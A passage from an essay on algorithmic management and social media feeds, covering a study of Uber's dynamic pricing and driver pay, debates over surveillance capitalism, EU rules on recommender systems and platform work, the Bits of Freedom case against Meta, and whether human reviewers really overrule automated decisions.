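The change in hourly pay depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. By that measure, pay fell by 3% after inflation, from £37.01 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. A British employment tribunal held that waiting for a job is work too. With waiting included, pay fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06, so most of the loss came from longer waits. By these figures, drivers were busy for roughly 60% of their time on the app before the change and 53% after. They paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance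 out of these amounts. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more.

Uber has said that its share of fares remained stable. Its average share per trip did stay at 25%, but it now takes a larger share of expensive trips and a smaller share of cheap ones. If one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40, Uber keeps £12.50 at a fixed 25%. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, it keeps £17, although its average rate is still 25%.

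Something like this happened in the real data. After paying the driver, Uber kept £8.47 per hour of driving between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, an increase of 38%. The study doesn't mention adjusting these amounts for inflation, which was high in Britain at the time, so the real increase may be much smaller.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict their pay. To test this, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022. One trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023, so the old pay patterns had become a much worse guide than the average. But a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new pay system does follow patterns.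 Drivers may learn them in time, though the models used over 60 facts about each trip and the pooled records of many drivers.

The drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000, and those with grievances may have been more likely to take part. Binns and colleagues also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting from other changes in the same period. Drivers said many new recruits had joined, which would lengthen waits under any pricing system. But these changes can't explain the uneven split of fares, which would have been impossible under a fixed commission.

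### Software as the employer's tool

The extra money from expensive trips went to Uber, a company with executives and shareholders. This fits the usual view among labour researchers that employers use workplace software to extend their control. Rosenblat and Stark argued that Uber controls its drivers by knowing far more than they do, and that its talk of technology and algorithms helps it do so. The legal scholar Veena Dubal compares the work to gambling, in which drivers stake their time on each job and the company sets the odds. In *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), the labour lawyers Antonio Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano argue that software expands employers' existing powers to direct, monitor and discipline people, and that labour law should restrain those powers.

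Kellogg and colleagues describe algorithms as the latest stage of a long struggle in which employers try to get more out of their workers and workers push back. Employers once used assembly lines to set the pace of work, and later used company rules and job descriptions to direct it. Algorithms now give them faster and more detailed information. Kellogg and colleagues also warn that employers who describe a system as fully automated may be playing down their own part in adjusting it, which leaves workers with nobody to blame. Employers could also use the idea that machines have taken over to play down their own role.

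Comparisons between firms support the labour researchers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk and CloudFactory, two online platforms, offered similar small tasks but organised them differently. Mechanical Turk made workers compete for each task, so they had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory ran its work more like an assembly line and limited the competition, which let people choose their hours more freely. If the technology determined how firms treat workers, the two platforms should have treated them more alike.

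### How workers get round the system

Workers have found many ways to evade or exploit the software. Uber drivers have switched off the app in certain neighbourhoods and logged out to avoid long trips. Freelancers on other platforms have asked clients to promise a high rating before starting a job, or worked for free to prevent a bad one. On Mechanical Turk, where only employers could give ratings, workers used an outside site called Turkopticon to warn one another about bad employers. Others wrote scripts that alerted them when good tasks appeared.

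These tactics can help individuals, but employers often respond. Some London drivers worked out Uber's share by asking passengers what they had paid, until Uber banned the question. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople software that selected which customers to approach without showing the reasons. The salespeople were paid commission and trusted their own judgement more than the software, so they pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

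Collective agreements have set firmer limits. Drivers at the delivery company UPS, through their union, won a rule that the company could not discipline them based on tracking data alone. UPS had a strong reason to want the data, since saving each driver one minute a day was worth almost $15 million a year. The agreement left the tracking in place but restricted how managers could use the data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software was in control.

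### Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and former professor at Harvard Business School, places the power with the firms. She argues that companies such as Google discovered that the data they collected while running a service could predict what people would do next, and that advertisers would pay for the predictions. Since the surest way to make a prediction come true is to influence the behaviour, she argues, these companies moved from watching people to steering them. She calls the power to shape people's behaviour for the profit of others "instrumentarian power". It doesn't require threats or particular beliefs, only that people do what is profitable. One of her examples is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which sent players to real places, including businesses that had paid for the visits.

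Unlike an employer's power over people who need wages, instrumentarian power would reach anyone who leaves a trail of data. Uber's plans combine the two kinds of power. In February 2024 its chief executive told investors that the company would focus on using drivers' preferences and behaviour to target trips, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

Critics reply that Zuboff overestimates how well companies can steer people. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that she takes the industry's sales pitch to advertisers too literally, and that the large technology companies owe their power mainly to monopoly. The experiments on feeds give him some support, since they mostly found small changes in attitude or none. So does the Uber study, in which Binns and colleagues argue that when there are too many drivers, they become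 reluctant to refuse badly paid trips for fear that another driver will accept. A surplus of drivers is enough to produce that fear, even if the company has no detailed knowledge of their psychology.

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, objected in a review in *The Baffler* that much of what Zuboff presents as new is ordinary capitalism. Firms have always tried to profit by controlling workers and customers, and data gives them another way to do it. Morozov is right about the motive, but the means can still matter. Software can set pay separately for every job and every worker, all day long, while hiding what the customer paid, and no foreman could have done that.

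Despite their differences, Zuboff, Doctorow and Morozov agree that companies hold the power and profit from it, and none of them describes a transfer of power from people to machines.

### Whether managers could stop using it

Defenders of the disempowerment thesis can accept most of this and still answer that competition constrains employers too. A delivery company that gave its drivers more time for each parcel might lose contracts to a rival that didn't. Managers could legally switch the software off, but doing so could ruin the firm. Kulveit's view that leaders end up serving their institutions supports this answer.

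Competition alone doesn't show that software has taken power from firms, because it constrained employers long before software did. A mill owner in the 1830s who alone shortened the working day also risked being undercut, but we wouldn't say the looms had taken power. Stronger evidence would be managers who can't explain the software's decisions, can't overrule them, or can't stop using it without serious losses. The clearest case would be a system that stays in place even though it harms both owners and workers. Uber's pricing doesn't look like one, since the company's takings rose.

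In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who use the tools said that an inability to follow the software's logic was a problem in their workplace, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Most managers reported neither problem, but these minorities are large enough to give some grounds for concern, since managers are supposed to be in charge.

The evidence on whether managers can overrule the software is more reassuring, at least in ordinary workplaces. *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, from the Joint Research Centre, argues that fully automating management is impossible in such workplaces. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, in *Algorithmic management in a work context*, note that in many traditional organisations the software still only recommends actions to a manager. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools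 had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But managers who accept nearly every recommendation may still feel autonomous, so a record of how often they reject recommendations would be better evidence.

In a more direct example, one police force appointed intelligence officers to make sure that colleagues acted on the output of a crime-prediction system. The officers instead began to direct patrols largely by their own interpretations.

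Jarrahi and colleagues add that software can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. A shop manager who no longer draws up the rota, like the clerk bound by a scoring program, has lost power to the people who chose the software.

Amazon scrapped a recruitment tool that ranked applicants for technical jobs after finding that it did not treat men and women equally. This was fairly easy to do because Amazon could go back to human recruiters. Uber could hardly match drivers and passengers without software, but it could return to a fixed commission, which it used until the early 2020s. A firm may be free to give up a pricing method but not automated dispatch, which is a much bigger step.

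The OECD also asked managers at firms without these tools why they had none. Cost was the most common reason in every country. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where a lack of skills did. So some firms manage without the software, partly because workers object. But this is weaker evidence against competitive pressure than it seems. In Japan, 60% of firms use none of these tools, so a firm without them has many rivals in the same position. An American firm without them would lack something that nine in ten others have.

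## Can people still overrule these systems?

### The case that people remain in control

Some firms could stop using the software that directs their workers, and some never adopted it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep this sort of control over AI in general. They describe AI as a tool that "we can and should remain in control of", and say that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

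Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's abilities from the power it has. A program may predict very well which patients will miss an appointment, but it can't cancel appointments until the hospital connects it to the booking system. People can also keep control without checking every decision, because engineers can give a program only the access it needs, build in ways to halt it, and audit what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want such controls because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

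That commercial argument is weaker for feeds, because a feed that keeps people watching longer than they would like makes money for its owner, who has little reason to see this as a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about organisations using AI to pursue their own interests at other people's expense, but they mainly argue against the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger, and they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps" against it.

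Narayanan's earlier essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) explains where a company can intervene in a feed. The software predicts the chance that a user will like, comment on or share a post. The company decides how many points each response is worth, and posts with higher expected scores appear nearer the top.

In 2017, Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, the Washington Post reported in 2021. In an invented example, one post has a 12% chance of a like and no chance of an angry face, so it scores 0.12. Another has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry face, so it scores 0.05 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.25 and ranks first. In September 2020, Facebook cut the angry face to zero points, which would drop the second post to 0.05 and put the first one ahead. According to the company's internal documents, people then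 saw less misinformation in their feeds and were no less active. Facebook's managers could overrule the ranking system by changing one number, though they took three years to do it, and users could not change that number themselves.

A reply on LessWrong, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan's own forecasts can also sound less reassuring than the essay's title. According to the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, he has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. They could still get rid of the AI, but knowing when to do so would be harder.

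### What European law requires of feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users and regulators some of the control that only platforms used to have. Any platform with a recommender system must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in deciding what people see. If it offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them easily and at any time.

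Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their data. A chronological feed of followed accounts would qualify. These platforms must assess each year whether their design creates systemic risks, such as harm to mental health or elections, and take steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit.

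Platforms have complied unevenly with even the simplest duty. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) examined how Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had carried out the rules, partly through their audit reports. It also found that the page where Facebook should have listed the main parameters for its notifications was blank before an update in March 2025. Even a complete list would help users only if they could act on it.

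### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram users could choose a chronological feed over the profiled one, but the option was hard to find, and the apps switched back whenever the user closed them or moved to another section. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other groups first complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. When Meta refused to change the design, Bits of Freedom took it to court in Amsterdam.

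The group won on 2 October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that someone who picks a chronological feed has made a deliberate choice, and that opening another part of the app doesn't revoke it. It also reasoned that making people choose again every time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

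Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October, because the matter would no longer be urgent. On 28 October an appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so people voted with the old design still in place. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

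In March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*. Meta no longer contested the finding that it broke the law, at least in those proceedings, and argued mainly about urgency. The judges doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the old limit gave Meta too little incentive to comply. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Even the higher limit is small compared with Meta's revenue, which was more than $160 billion in 2024, or roughly $450 million a day.

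This is the clearest case so far of people outside a platform overruling its feed. A small organisation obtained a change that Meta had resisted, and Meta made it in half the minimum time it had said it needed. But the order applies only in the Netherlands, and in May 2026 Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, by campaigners at EDRi, points out that people who chose the alternative feed lost direct access to features such as private messages. The appeal judges didn't consider that complaint because Bits of Freedom had not tied any formal demand to it.

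### Regulators and addictive design

A chronological feed helps only the users who choose it, but the duty to reduce systemic risks could change the feed for everyone. In February 2024 the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, opened an investigation into TikTok that covered addictive design. In April it opened a second, into a scheme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, and in August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU.

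In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new videos can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion based on the $186 billion that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to take in during 2025. In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, put the possible fine at up to $12 billion.

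In November the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends, and that these "rabbit holes" can harm people when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. This differs from the claim that feeds turn moderates into extremists, for which the evidence is weak. The Commission objects that TikTok didn't properly assess or reduce the risk of showing a sad teenager one sad video after another, so it doesn't need to show that the teenager's wishes changed.

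Penalties of this size could make redesigning cheaper than refusing, and they would apply to competitors too. A platform that removes infinite scroll may lose viewers to rivals that keep it, but it has much less to lose if all of them must remove it. That would weaken the competitive pressure that the disempowerment thesis relies on. But all these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to wait for platforms to propose new designs, because platforms could easily challenge the Commission's own idea of a lawful feed on technical grounds.

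### How many people change their feed

The value of an opt-out depends partly on whether people use it. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research that would cover, among other things, how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants were already using the chronological feed when the study began. X puts that feed in a tab next to the algorithmic one, which suggests that some people will use an alternative when it is one tap away. However, the participants had volunteered for the study and may not resemble other users.

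Smaller adjustments may do less than users expect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Pressing "dislike" prevented only 12% of recommendations similar to the rejected video, "not interested" prevented 11%, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. YouTube replied that it doesn't intend these buttons to block whole topics, since that could create echo chambers.

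Low use of an opt-out wouldn't prove that people have lost control, because many prefer a personalised feed. But the Digital Services Act lets platforms make that feed the default, so if few people opt out, platforms decide which feed most people see.

### Human decisions about platform workers

Workers have more to lose than feed users from a bad automated decision, and the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive gives them stronger rights. It covers people who get work through digital platforms, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees.

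Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and platforms may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. They must evaluate, at least every two years, how these systems affect people. The staff who carry out the evaluations must have the training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority.

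A person, not software, must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also demand an explanation of an important decision and ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. On paper, a driver whose account Uber blocked would be able to contest the decision.

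EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*; Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the rules, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Unions fear that some of the remaining countries will weaken their existing protections when they adopt the rules.

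Germany was among the countries without a law. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes a further difficulty there: food delivery platforms use couriers hired by subcontractors. The upper house of the German parliament suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly.

Some automated decisions are also hard to contest because workers can't see them. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork whose invitations from clients gradually stop. Unlike a courier whose account is blocked, a freelancer who drops from the first page of search results to the fourth may never learn that there is a decision to appeal.

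### Workers outside the platforms

The directive does not protect warehouse or call-centre workers, and other EU laws fill only some of the gap. The AI Act only obliges employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI and to ensure human oversight, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Many scheduling and monitoring tools are ordinary software rather than AI, so the Act does not cover them. Data protection law does, but *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set impossible targets.

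The Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. Trade unions want the Act to keep humans in control of algorithmic management, while employers' groups warn that too much regulation will damage competitiveness. The responsible commissioner hoped to have a proposal in early December 2026. The Platform Work Directive took three years to pass, and governments then had another two to apply it. If the Act took as long, warehouse workers would get their new rights at the end of 2031.

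Existing laws and institutions may already restrain employers more than these gaps suggest. In *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, Stan (2026) cites the OECD's survey of managers, in which 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% of European firms. Stan attributes the difference to the law. Stronger unions or different management habits could explain part of it, and European managers may be more reluctant to admit to the practice. Even so, firms in rich countries with access to much the same software use it very differently, which would be surprising if competition left them no choice.

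Aloisi and De Stefano cite another reason to doubt that human control must make a firm less competitive. In an OECD experiment at three German firms, consulting workers about new technology improved their jobs and preserved the gains in productivity. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, but Krueger's model of the two teams would predict the opposite.

### Feeling in control

Many people don't feel they have much say over AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much control they thought they had over whether AI is used in their lives (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). More than half answered "not too much" or "none", and more than half wanted more control. The question covered AI in general, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from a bank's fraud checks to TikTok.

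Aloisi and De Stefano report that in an EU survey of small and medium-sized firms published in October 2026, nearly half distrusted AI for decisions about staff. Yet 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Some firms may be using tools they don't trust, or the distrust may be mostly among firms that don't use them.

These answers are a poor measure of actual control. People can lose control without noticing. When a browser extension reordered people's feeds in an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, most participants noticed no effect. People can also feel in control when they aren't. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues tested social media feeds with and without settings for adjusting them. Participants were more satisfied with a feed that had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When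 the feed didn't behave as expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

A platform could therefore improve its survey results by adding a slider that does nothing. People can also underestimate their influence, and the London driver who suspected Uber's system of ignoring them may have been wrong. A better test would be to change a setting or refuse a job and measure what the software does next.

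### When a reviewer only approves the output

The right to a human decision has a similar weakness, since a person can approve whatever the software recommends. Uber told Dutch courts that its staff reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it had closed for suspected fraud. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that the human involvement in several of these cases had been little more than symbolic, and that Uber could not show its staff had made a real decision.

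From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks were allowed to change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

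A low rate of changes doesn't by itself show a problem, because clerks should rarely overrule software that is rarely wrong. But if the software was wrong about 50 people in every 1,000, clerks who changed at most ten of those 1,000 results would have left at least 40 mistakes in place, even if every change they made was correct.

Some reviewers don't defer to the system, as with the police intelligence officers assigned to a crime-prediction system. The officers had standing in their organisation and knew the work, whereas the Polish clerks had a queue of people waiting and a supervisor to answer to. The Platform Work Directive tries to put reviewers in a position more like the officers' by requiring training and forbidding punishment for overruling the system. But it doesn't set a minimum time per case, and a reviewer with thirty seconds for each blocked account will probably uphold most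 of the blocks.

The Polish clerks hardly ever overruled the software, but the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system lacked a proper legal basis. The government scrapped it in 2019, too late to help unemployed people whom the software had put in the wrong group in 2014.
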